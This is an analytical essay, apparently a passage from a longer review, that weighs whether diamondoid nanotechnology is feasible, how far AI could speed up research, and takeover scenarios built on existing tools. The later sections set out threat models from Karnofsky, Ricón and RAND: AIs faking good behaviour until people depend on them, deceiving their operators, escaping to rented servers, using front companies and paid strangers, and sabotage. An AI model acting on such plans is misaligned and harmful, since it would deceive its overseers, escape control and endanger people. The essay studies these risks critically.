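titotal's 60 years is also a guess, with no calculation behind it. Its advantage is that it states its assumption, the current rate of research, so readers can tell when it needs revising.

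### Objections from physics and chemistry

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to work among atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers, only machines that guide reactive molecules into place, as enzymes do. Smalley replied that such machines would need something very like an enzyme, and that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon.

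The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says Smalley attacked because he feared that alarm about nanotechnology would threaten government funding. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether his chemical objections were correct. None of the experts who spoke to GiveWell suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

The physicist Richard Jones makes a more careful objection in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004). Engineers can't simply shrink a familiar machine, because at the nanoscale water is effectively so thick that momentum hardly matters, surrounding molecules constantly knock the parts about, and surfaces stick together. Jones doesn't think Drexler's approach breaks any physical law, but he calls it "the least likely to deliver results". He would rather copy cells, whose soft parts make use of the random motion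 that would disturb a machine made of gears.

Drexler's answer to the shaking is stiffness. If an arm has stiffness *s*, heat moves its tip by a typical distance of

√(*kT* / *s*),

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. If the stiffness is only 0.1 newtons per metre, it wobbles by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the whole distance. Drexler therefore wants diamond for the final machines, and he accepts that a device made of soft biological materials could not position small molecules accurately.

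But diamond is hard to use for machines that operate in the open. The molecules needed to build it are so reactive that the work requires a vacuum. A microscopic machine has to let in raw materials, and a pump small enough to fit it might leak or use too much energy to maintain the vacuum. A water-filled machine can use enzymes instead, but enzymes have to flex to work, so the machine would lose the rigid positioning that was the reason for building it and become a complicated and probably inferior cell.

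This argument is good against diamond bacteria but much weaker against a factory, which can run in a vacuum chamber with a power supply and doesn't need to reproduce faster than bacteria to make something useful.

Whether diamond machines would be stronger than living things depends on the kind of strength. The blogger bhauth points out in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* that a large diamond crystal withstands impact less well than some materials made of protein.

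### What living cells prove

Drexler's best evidence is that cells are already full of molecular machines. Ribosomes build proteins one amino acid at a time, following genetic instructions, and molecular motors drive our muscles. Algae copy themselves using sunlight, air, water and a few minerals. So self-replicating molecular machinery is certainly possible.

However, a ribosome makes only proteins, so the existence of cells doesn't prove that anyone could make diamond gears, a factory that builds whatever its owner asks for, or a replicator that outcompetes natural ones. Jones would be surprised if anyone managed the last of these, because evolution has had billions of years to adapt life to the physics of its own scale. In 2004 he called it unrealistic for the next 20 years, and he was right. One can reply that evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, and that engineers have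 surpassed it at other things, such as flying faster than sound.

In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal gave a 0 to 10 percent chance that a self-copying diamondoid factory is possible at all, but was more than 95 percent sure that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible in some material. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thought superintelligent AI might do the research within a few years, gave about 80 percent for the diamondoid factory and about 95 percent for the broader claim. They nearly agree on the broader claim, which the existence of cells supports, but their estimates for diamond differ by a factor of at least eight.

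Yudkowsky also commented that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" makes people worry that there is no known way to build with diamond. The new phrase excludes very little, because covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, also hold ordinary bacteria together. Dropping "diamondoid" also removes some of the support that made nanotechnology a good example, since Drexler's calculations rely heavily on stiff materials.

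### Carbon on silicon

In 2023 titotal described research on diamond mechanosynthesis as "fairly dead", but added that it might revive. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with support from the Canadian government, has since made real progress on a closely related line of work and hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers.

The company began by inverting the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures a tiny current between them. Researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the tip are arranged, so the tip is an unreliable chemical tool. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) instead stood tall, identical molecules on the surface and moved a flat piece of crystalline silicon over them. Each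 molecule acts as a tip of known structure that images the silicon and can then react with it at a chosen point. The team removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials by positioning alone, without using voltage.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports the next step, placing carbon. The tool was an adamantane cage in which a germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms, and it is related to the tool in the old simulations. At 4 kelvin (about −269 °C), it left its carbon at the chosen place on hydrogen-coated silicon in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent). The team also arranged nine pairs in an X and lengthened some pairs into chains of four atoms.

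On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind only 54 percent of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead, according to *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026). They then designed a tool for removing silicon, mainly by replacing the germanium atom with carbon to make a stronger bond. It worked in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvin.

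These results answer part of Smalley's objection, because they show that a tool can release carbon at a chosen place without an enzyme or water. They don't address Jones's concern, which was about ordinary temperatures. By the formula above, cooling an arm from room temperature to 4 kelvin steadies it as much as making it 75 times stiffer.

The company is also a long way from a factory. Its X contains 18 carbon atoms. If each placement works 93 percent of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a series of nine placements succeeds about half the time, and a series of 100 about once in 1,400 attempts. A part with a million carbon atoms would take half a million placements. For an even chance of finishing it without an error, the failure rate would have to fall from 7 percent to about 0.00014 percent. Correcting mistakes would make this easier, and Blue and colleagues have already removed a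 stray silicon atom. But each tool molecule places carbon only once, so the operators have to move to a fresh one every time.

AI is starting to do some of the laboratory work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that moves individual molecules to build materials, a task that Moriarty had suggested for machine learning. Scientists also use AI to design proteins, which should make the early steps easier in both Drexler's 1981 route and Yudkowsky's scenario, since both begin with proteins. However, Jones doubts that soft machines made of materials like proteins could be used to develop hard ones, and better protein design doesn't resolve that doubt.

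titotal's estimate assumed the research pace of 2023. The pace has since increased, so a somewhat shorter estimate would be reasonable, but there is little basis for saying how much shorter. The company has achieved roughly the first of the collaboration's four stages, on an easier material, three years after the first three were due. Nobody has come close to the last one, a factory that can build another factory, and success at placing carbon is weak evidence about how long that will take.

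### Why feasibility is still unsettled

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed Drexler's proposal in 2006. According to GiveWell, the reviewers identified no specific error in his calculations, but they didn't think anyone could use them to predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of a real system. They recommended experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, though it gave the subject only two pages and seems to have been assessing the older idea of mobile assemblers.

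The Ottawa experiments help explain why calculation wasn't enough. Exploratory engineering depends on safety margins, and a designer can leave a wide margin for the strength of a gear or the wobble of an arm. But whether a tool releases its carbon depends largely on which of two bonds breaks first. Blue and colleagues calculated that the bond to the tool takes 5.213 electronvolts to break and the bond to the surface 5.184. This difference of about half a percent is too small for such calculations to be trusted. Taken at face value, it slightly favours the tool keeping its carbon, yet on coated silicon the tool nearly always released it. When the team raised the strength of the tool bond to 5.488 electronvolts, the tool kept its carbon every time, as they had expected.

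So the method worked when there was a reasonable margin but gave no clear answer when there wasn't. A nanofactory would need many reactions, each with its own margin, and nobody has tested more than a few. The missed dates don't prove that such a factory is impossible. But a lower bound is only useful if people can be confident in it, and forty years after *Engines of Creation*, informed estimates of the chance that a diamond nanofactory is possible still range from almost nothing to 80 percent.

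## Whether AI research could bring distant technology near

titotal's guess that molecular nanotechnology is at least 60 years away assumes that research continues at the pace of 2023. People who include such technology in takeover arguments usually expect AI to do the research, and to do it much faster. If they are right, a technology that would take humans 150 years could arrive within a few years of the AI, and even someone who cares only about the near future would have to take it into account.

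### A century of research in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse's detailed version of this argument, in their 2025 paper, begins with the supply of researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while AI's capacity for research was growing much faster when they wrote. Each year, running a model of a given ability became about ten times cheaper and companies had about 2.5 times as much computing power, so they could run about 25 times as many copies. This makes little difference while AI can do only a small part of a researcher's job. But once AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within twenty years and perhaps within ten, total research effort grows nearly as fast as AI's contribution.

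Progress rises less than proportionally with the number of researchers, because the easy discoveries in a field tend to come first and people who work at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard model from growth economics and calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century's worth of progress. A rough check gives a similar figure. If human research effort grew 4 percent a year, it would increase about 50-fold over the next century. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time would take about ten times as many researchers, which makes the increase about 500-fold.

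In their cautious scenario, once AI research effort catches up with human effort, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Their conclusion therefore depends far less on the exact growth rate than on whether extra thinking can make up for shortages of other things research needs, such as equipment and time to run experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these shortages would slow progress, and they raise their estimate of the required research effort tenfold to allow for them. They also expect that researchers with so much capacity for thought would plan each experiment extremely carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, overall progress could still amount to a century's worth if mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced enough.

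The point about averages is correct, but a takeover scenario that needs a particular machine is limited by the slowest step in developing that machine. For example, centuries of progress in mathematics would not by themselves put carbon atoms in place. The average matters more for a lower-bound argument, since an AI that could use any sufficiently powerful technology would pick one it could develop quickly. But most weapons other than software are physical objects that somebody has to build and test.

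### The work that AI cannot speed up

Let *D* be the technological distance, *a* the share of the work that AI can speed up, and *s* the factor by which it does so. Counting from the day such AI is available, the technology arrives after

*T* = *D* × [(1 − *a*) + *a* / *s*]

years. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if only part of it can use extra processors. The table gives *T* for a technology 150 years away.

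| Share of the work that AI can speed up | AI works 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 83 years | 76 years | 75 years |
| 90 percent | 29 years | 16 years | 15 years |
| 99 percent | 16 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |

If AI can speed up only half the work, making that half infinitely fast instead of 100 times as fast saves less than a year. People who argue about how intelligent AI will become are often arguing about the size of the speedup, *s*, but the date depends more on *a*, the share of the work that AI can speed up.

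The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the rest of the work as fixed when better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose AI speeds up half the work 100-fold. If careful planning also cuts the time spent on the other half to a fifth, the technology arrives in 16 years instead of 76. Two people who agree about how long an experiment takes can therefore disagree by decades about when the technology will arrive, because they disagree about how many experiments a good enough scientist would need.

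Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that they would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". By the formula, AI that works 100 times as fast would have to speed up about 91 percent of the work to make overall progress ten times as fast.

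Amodei's main reason is that a few new tools and techniques, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often several each, so he thinks the discoveries depend more on skill than on lengthy experiments. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. This is decent evidence that biology is short of good ideas. However, biologists spent some of those years on experiments to find out what CRISPR did, and nobody could have thought of using it to edit genes without those experiments.

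Amodei is very sceptical about fitting 100 years of biology into one year, because experiments take time and many depend on the results of earlier ones. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. These views are consistent if the delay is roughly constant, so that a certain number of experiments must be done in sequence and everything else can be done in parallel. On Amodei's view, a technology 200 years away might then arrive only slightly later than one 100 years away, whereas under the formula it would take twice as long.

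The share of the work that AI can speed up also differs a great deal between fields.

| Field | What research needs besides thinking |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very little, since a computer can check a proof |
| AI | Computing power to train and test models |
| Biology | Cells and animals, which grow at their own pace, and trials on people |
| Particle physics | Data from bigger accelerators, which take years to build |
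| Molecular machines | Clean surfaces, sharp images of them, and many attempts |

### Experiments on molecular machines

An AI designing a new kind of molecular machine would need to know how the machine's parts behave, and nobody has made most of those parts. This is the main reason to think the research would take repeated experiments, however intelligent the AI.

Engineers sometimes build a complicated device from a blueprint and it works the first time. An experienced engineer can do this with a circuit board, for example, because manufacturers have already tested every chip on it and published how each one behaves. There is no comparable catalogue of tested parts for molecular machines.

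The obvious alternative is simulation. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms and electrons, so in principle a computer could work out what any molecular machine would do. But titotal explains in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that the equations are too hard to solve exactly, so researchers use approximations, and a good calculation can still occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks.

Approximations keep improving, though, and researchers can check a fast method against a slower, more accurate one or against published measurements. A designer can also avoid the hard cases. To build with proteins, for instance, an AI would need to find only a few whose folding is easy to predict, rather than predict how every protein folds. Once it understood a small set of parts, it could combine them without simulating every atom, much as circuit designers do not simulate the electrons in each transistor.

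These replies are reasonable, and they suggest that a very capable AI would need far fewer experiments than people would, though they don't show that it would need none. The Ottawa team could not tell from its calculations whether its tool would release carbon, so it had to try the tool. An AI could look for parts with wider margins, but it would still have to test the first ones.

The pace of research depends on how many experiments must wait for earlier results, as well as on the total number. Extra laboratories help only with experiments that can run at the same time. Suppose that developing a machine takes 1,000 rounds of experiments, each lasting a week and planned from the results of the last. The work would take about 19 years, even if AI analysed every result instantly. If better planning cut the number of rounds to 200, and robots finished each one in a day, it would take less than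 seven months.

titotal doubts that robots would come to the rescue so quickly. People have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment, and a large part of the work is finding out what went wrong last time, such as a colleague contaminating the samples by accident. An automated laboratory could remove some of these delays, but building one would be a huge project in itself, and the AI would have to do it without nanotechnology.

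### A million superintelligences

In the comments on the essay, Kokotajlo said the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could develop a nanofactory in a few years, not how fast ordinary science moves. He thought that if it took them ten years or more, they would probably have better ways to take over.

He started with an extreme case, a galactic empire of superintelligences with a million years to spend. 

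Kokotajlo and titotal agreed that the empire would almost certainly succeed if such a machine is possible at all. They disagreed about how much less would be enough. Kokotajlo thought insight, experiments or computing power might run short. He expected a million superintelligences to have plenty of insight, but could not decide which of the other two would be the limit. titotal expected it to be experiments.

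Kokotajlo guessed about a 50 percent chance of "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing", and about a 5 percent chance that it would be made of diamondoid. titotal guessed that a million superintelligences would not manage it in a few years. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made his number up and said that, as far as he could tell, titotal had too.

He did suggest a way to improve on guessing. Humans have not yet done enough research to build a nanofactory, and nobody knows whether it would take ten times as much, a thousand times or a trillion times. So one could give each further power of ten an equal chance of being enough, say 5 percent, if the smaller amounts were not. The chance that *n* powers of ten are enough is then

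1 − 0.95^*n*.

If superintelligences could do a million times as much research as humans have done so far, the chance of success is about 26 percent. If experiments limit progress and they could run only a thousand times as many, it is about 14 percent. Reaching 50 percent would take 13 or 14 tenfold increases in research. The 5 percent was only an example, and with 10 percent instead, a millionfold increase gives 47 percent. But the calculation does show that the two of them needed to estimate how many more experiments the AI could run. titotal proposed modelling a case in which an AI blackmails the dictator of a small country into starting a research programme, but neither had the energy to do it.

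They also disagreed about who would do the physical work. titotal thought that an AI working in secret would have to rely on human laboratory staff, who work at human speed, or spend years building an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo replied that he had not assumed secrecy. He thought superintelligences could build the laboratory in a year or two if an obedient nation carried out their instructions. titotal doubted that so many superintelligences would cooperate, and expected somebody in the obedient nation to warn the rest of the world. titotal also asked why an AI with enough control to prevent such a warning would need nanotechnology.

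This is a serious problem for scenarios in which an AI uses nanotechnology to take over, because an AI that already commands a nation has much of the power that the nanotechnology was supposed to provide. Kokotajlo later said he had not meant that nanotechnology must come before a takeover, and titotal answered that in that case nanotechnology had no bearing on whether AI could defeat humanity. An AI might be able to get the laboratories without blackmailing or controlling anyone, since a company that hoped to profit from new materials might willingly build them for an AI it trusted.

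Kokotajlo's last argument was that the same reasoning would have ruled out cars, flying machines, films and thinking machines in 1600, because no engineer of the time could see how to build them. titotal replied that a forecaster who predicted they were at least 100 years away would have been right. Kokotajlo thought the prediction would have been more like 5,000 years, because a forecaster in 1600 would have expected progress to continue at the same pace. By his figures, the world economy took about 600 years to double then and takes about 20 now. At the old pace, a hundredfold increase in output would have taken about 4,000 years, but it took about 400.

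Kokotajlo is right that a forecast based on the current pace can fail badly if the pace changes. But his examples are all inventions that worked. In 1600 many learned people also hoped to turn lead into gold. Physicists have since made gold from other metals in particle accelerators, at a cost far above its price. titotal similarly argued that for every idea that changed the world, a hundred proved too expensive, impractical or unworkable. Faster research speeds up both the development of possible technologies and the discovery that others are impossible.

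### The case for slower change

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that even if AI comes to dominate the world, this could happen gradually over many decades or even hundreds of years. If so, technology expected in 100 to 200 years might not arrive much sooner than that.

Vinding points out that people already use their best machines to design better ones. He takes an example from the technologist Ramez Naam: the chip maker Intel designs its next chips on computers that run on its existing ones, yet its growth slowed as it became larger. Vinding also doubts that a shortage of programmers is the main limit on AI progress. If a million times as many agents were suddenly writing software, he argues, hardware and energy would become the limit, and removing that limit would mean expanding much of the economy.

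The Intel example is weaker than the argument about hardware and energy. Intel's computers took over some of the calculation, but human engineers still made the decisions, so by the formula the gains had to level off. The example doesn't show what would happen if AI did the engineers' work too. The need for hardware and energy would remain even then. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that robots could eventually build the power plants and factories, including factories that make more robots. They expect this to start gradually because people would have to help build the first ones.

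Vinding grants that the growth rate of the world economy has jumped before. He bases his doubts about another jump on recent trends in hardware and economic growth, but such trends would be a less reliable guide if AI, rather than people, did most of the research.

### AI's research ability in 2026

AI companies have the best measurements of how much AI speeds up research, because they use it heavily and keep records. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* puts Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours on software tasks, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that task length doubled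 every four months in METR's original measurements, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in its November 2026 update. MacAskill and Moorhouse had used a doubling time of seven months, and expected AI to manage many month-long tasks in three to six years. If task length doubles every four months, it would take about 15 months to grow from 12 hours to a working month of about 170 hours.

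These results apply mainly to software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the successful ones earn a reward. The method has worked well in programming and mathematics, and in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Results are worse where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Laboratory science falls in between. An experiment eventually shows whether an idea works, but it may take weeks instead of seconds, so a model would learn much more slowly.

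Ordinary work inside AI companies is also harder for AI agents than the tests. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Their success depended heavily on the kind of work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

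*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such records with the popular forecasts. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the length estimated from METR's trend was 33 times what OpenAI had recorded in its own work and 41 times what Google had. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which is a better reason to distrust the trend as a guide to real research than a constant gap would be. A constant 33-fold gap would mean only a delay of about five doublings, or about 20 months if task length doubles every four months.

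An overall speed-up is more informative than task length, because it includes the parts of the work that AI doesn't do. METR estimated one in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders can't fully check these findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

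If AI caused all of a twofold speed-up, the formula implies that it can speed up at least half of the work of AI research. The researcher Tom Davidson draws a similar lesson in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although the growth of its computing power had not accelerated, so he rules out the strong version of some economists' view that a shortage of computing power would cancel most of the benefit of extra AI labour. He still thinks computing power could become the limit later. He says that whether AI that improves AI would keep accelerating "could go either way", which matches the roughly even odds MacAskill and Moorhouse gave in 2025.

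*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that compares models more directly. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment did not measure the gain over working without AI, and it used a task on which participants could quickly see whether a change had helped.

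AI research is unusually easy to speed up because its experiments run on computers. Even if the twofold speed-up applied to every science, a technology 150 years away would still take 75 years. AI could shorten that by first improving itself and then designing better laboratory robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mass production to make such robots cheap, but in 2025 they judged general-purpose robots about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person.

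## Takeover arguments that use only existing tools

If laboratory work stays slow, an AI that wanted to take over soon would have to rely on existing tools. Several writers have tried to work out how far it could get without nanotechnology. Some also leave out intelligence far beyond the human level, so the AI's main advantages are its numbers and speed.

### Several hundred million workers

Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 a single AI system arrives that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer. He also assumes that its copies cooperate to overthrow humanity, because he wants to know only whether they would succeed.

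The next step concerns computing power. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained a human-level AI owns enough computers to run a great many copies. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is

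10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million.

That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel when Karnofsky wrote, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then do well-paid work such as programming, research and financial trading, and use the income to rent more computers. Some could look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky thinks there might quickly be billions of copies, with an economy of their own at least as large as the human one.

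He adapted both figures from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. His figure for running the AI is a tenth of the report's central estimate. He says the report's central assumptions would give even more copies, but later. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such brain-based estimates unreliable, so the argument still depends on a speculative forecast even though it avoids speculative weapons.

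The argument can tolerate a large error, though. If training took a thousand times less computation, or each copy needed a thousand times more, the company could run about 320,000 copies, still more than Google had employees. If both were true, it could run about 320, and the AI would need vastly more copies to outnumber Google's workforce.

Developments since 2020 have changed the number of copies in both directions. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2025 figures, running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper every year, which allows more copies. But newer models reason at length before they answer, so a hard task takes far more computation than a quick reply, which allows fewer copies. With reinforcement learning, a company may already be running its model on a large scale before training ends.

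The bigger change is that AI has developed unevenly, rather than as a single system that suddenly matches a remote worker at everything. Present models beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that look no harder. This makes it hard to say when Karnofsky's count should start, or which jobs in his scenario the first few million copies could do.

### Somewhere safe to run

People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to foresee this and behave well while companies and armies come to depend on them, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that would fail. In the meantime, the AIs would look for a headquarters where they could run servers and factories without interference.

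AIs might get a site of their own by paying, deceiving or threatening people who could rent the property for them. Or they might stay where they are and fool the company that runs them into thinking its servers are busy with profitable work. If they already operated a country's drones and other weapons, they could defend some territory or strike a deal with its government.

The headquarters would then grow from its own earnings. For a long time it might look like only a suspicious business. Once it had enough weapons and supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

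Running only a few AIs would not remove the danger, because most of the world's computers would still be for rent, and one escaped AI could earn money, rent servers and copy itself. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Safety would depend almost entirely on preventing the first escape.

People have done most of these things, though not all at once. Criminals hide behind front companies, and rebels have held territory for decades. The doubtful assumption is that the AIs would cooperate. Many companies and governments will have AI, and their systems might keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that this would not protect people if the AIs sided with each other.

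That is true, but Karnofsky assumes the cooperation rather than arguing for it. Copies of one model might well share a goal, but models that rival companies trained in different ways are less likely to. If half of the world's AIs stayed loyal, the defenders would also have hundreds of millions of tireless workers. Without the assumption, his argument shows that an AI attack could be very large, which is alarming, but not that it would succeed.

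### Ricón's restricted AI

The blogger José Luis Ricón assumes even less in his Nintil post *Set Sail For Fail?* He notes that stories of AI takeover usually rely on advanced nanotechnology, an AI that rapidly makes itself more intelligent, or persuasion that can convince anyone of anything. He finds such stories hard to judge because any of these abilities might run into physical limits.

So he supposes none of them is possible. His AI designs weapons that a present-day engineer would recognise, persuades people no better than the best human con artist, and can improve itself only a little. It is still fast, perfectly remembers everything ever made public, and can make plans too complicated for people to work out in a reasonable time.

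Ricón thinks an argument should use only the premises it needs. He agrees with the complaint that nanotechnology is a "burdensome detail" in AI takeover arguments, though he accepts that an AI with nanotechnology would be more dangerous than one without it. He would make the simpler case first and add the rest afterwards.

The rule is sound, but leaving nanotechnology out is different from assuming it is impossible. That assumption is an extra premise, which Yudkowsky, for one, would reject. Ricón's argument doesn't need it as long as new technology would help the AI at least as much as it would help people.

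He also assumes, in the AI's favour, that safety research has failed and that somebody has deliberately given the AI the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. Like Karnofsky, he is asking whether a hostile AI could win, and the answer doesn't show how likely a hostile AI is.

To show that the remaining advantages are enough, Ricón imagines that everyone at Google has a perfect memory, thinks 100 times faster and can share thoughts without meetings. Much of what slows down a large company would disappear. He thinks this Google could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time. Measured in hours of work, its workforce is less than a tenth of the one Karnofsky starts with, so Ricón's argument requires a much smaller AI.

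But the comparison relies on intuition, and intuitions about Google differ. A company can be very good at software and still bad at seizing territory. Ricón himself thinks that intelligence brings less and less benefit in situations that are hard to predict. He doubts that any AI could set off a civil war through a chain of small, odd actions, because nobody can model the world that accurately.

Ricón is similarly doubtful about persuasion. Hitler won over a country that was already angry about its defeat in the First World War, but Ricón thinks no orator could have convinced it that paperclips were the only thing worth making. An AI that needs human supporters would therefore have to offer them something they already want, such as money.

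Most of Ricón's scenarios follow from this. In one, the AI founds a company under a false identity and hires people who never meet the founder to develop robots until the factory can run without them. In another, it pays strangers to do separate jobs that add up to something none of them would have agreed to. Others involve sabotage of military equipment or attacks on military leaders. Ricón notes that the first plan might fail because employees talk about their work, and someone would eventually notice how much this small company was achieving.

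He doubts that an AI could hide by copying itself onto ordinary computers around the world. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory just to load, and he expected more capable systems to need far more. Only large data centres could run such systems, and a handful of companies own most of these centres and guard them fairly well.

People who read Ricón's draft thought he was too confident. One told him about a simulation of training large models over the internet, in which spreading the hardware across eight cities on three continents made training take at most 3.5 times as long. Others noted that engineers keep finding ways to make models smaller. Ricón conceded that he might be wrong if models shrank enough to run on poorly protected machines. Measurements of model size and network speed can settle this disagreement.

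### Whether existing weapons could kill everyone

RAND's 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer and two co-authors, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove it. They took three dangers that people already regard as threats to humanity's existence and asked, for each, what it would take to kill everyone and what an AI would have to be able to do.

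The table combines Vermeer's account in Scientific American with passages from the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The last column covers takeover, which the team did not study.

| Means | Could it kill everyone? | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way, even with all of the more than 12,000 warheads | A credible threat might be enough to make governments obey |
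| Engineered pathogens | The team could not rule it out, but the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves | They might serve as a threat, but their use would kill people the AI needs |
| Gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide | Yes, in large enough amounts, though it was unclear what AI would contribute | Probably too slow to win a conflict |

Extinction is a demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer notes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species, so by RAND's definition the human race would have survived. But the survivors would not be running any governments, and an AI that could keep itself going would face little opposition.

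The team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe people out: the goal of doing so, control of physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, the ability to get people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after people were gone. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

To take over, the AI would still need a hostile goal, some control of physical systems and some human help. It would not have to survive without people, because it could keep them working. Existential Risk Observatory points out that once in control, it could order people to make the weapons needed to cause human extinction, and past genocides needed little technology.

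The team could say a lot about warheads because people have studied them for 80 years, but keeping to known means left it unable to assess dangers that nobody has listed. It also examined each means mostly on its own, though the report acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine them, for example by using nuclear weapons on the survivors of a pandemic.

### Chips, power and repairs

An AI that killed its opponents might also destroy itself, because people provide the electricity, cooling and spare parts that its servers need. The RAND team writes that if enough people died in a pandemic, the infrastructure that AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

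Some of these needs are much more urgent than others. A power grid without staff would probably fail within days or weeks, but chips last longer. Suppose 10 percent of an AI's working chips break every year and nobody makes new ones. Half of them would still work after six and a half years, and about an eighth after 20. The AI would therefore have years to learn how to make chips, but only if its electricity supply was secure.

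Karnofsky answers that the AI would have people on its side. Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. Farmers fed kings, for example, because refusing was dangerous and hard to organise. Workers can use this dependence against a ruler only if they know whom they are serving and can stop together. The staff of a power station supply whoever pays the bill, and they may not know that the customer is an AI.

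Karnofsky also expects people to depend on AI. If it ran much of the economy, switching it all off would be very costly, and people might put off the decision for too long.

This is a good reply to the claim that an AI could never take over while it needs people, but it is less convincing once the conflict is open. Workers who learned that they were supplying a hostile AI could strike, sabotage equipment or help the other side, and an AI that relied on threats would have to watch millions of them. The need for human labour is therefore a strong objection to scenarios in which everyone dies at once, but a weaker one to scenarios in which most people keep working.

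The RAND team says an AI would need either human assistance or "generally capable robotics" to act in the physical world. Ricón agrees that without nanotechnology, which could bypass ordinary supply chains, the AI he describes would need cooperative people or many general-purpose robots. He is unsure that anyone can design great robots without trial and error and experts on site.

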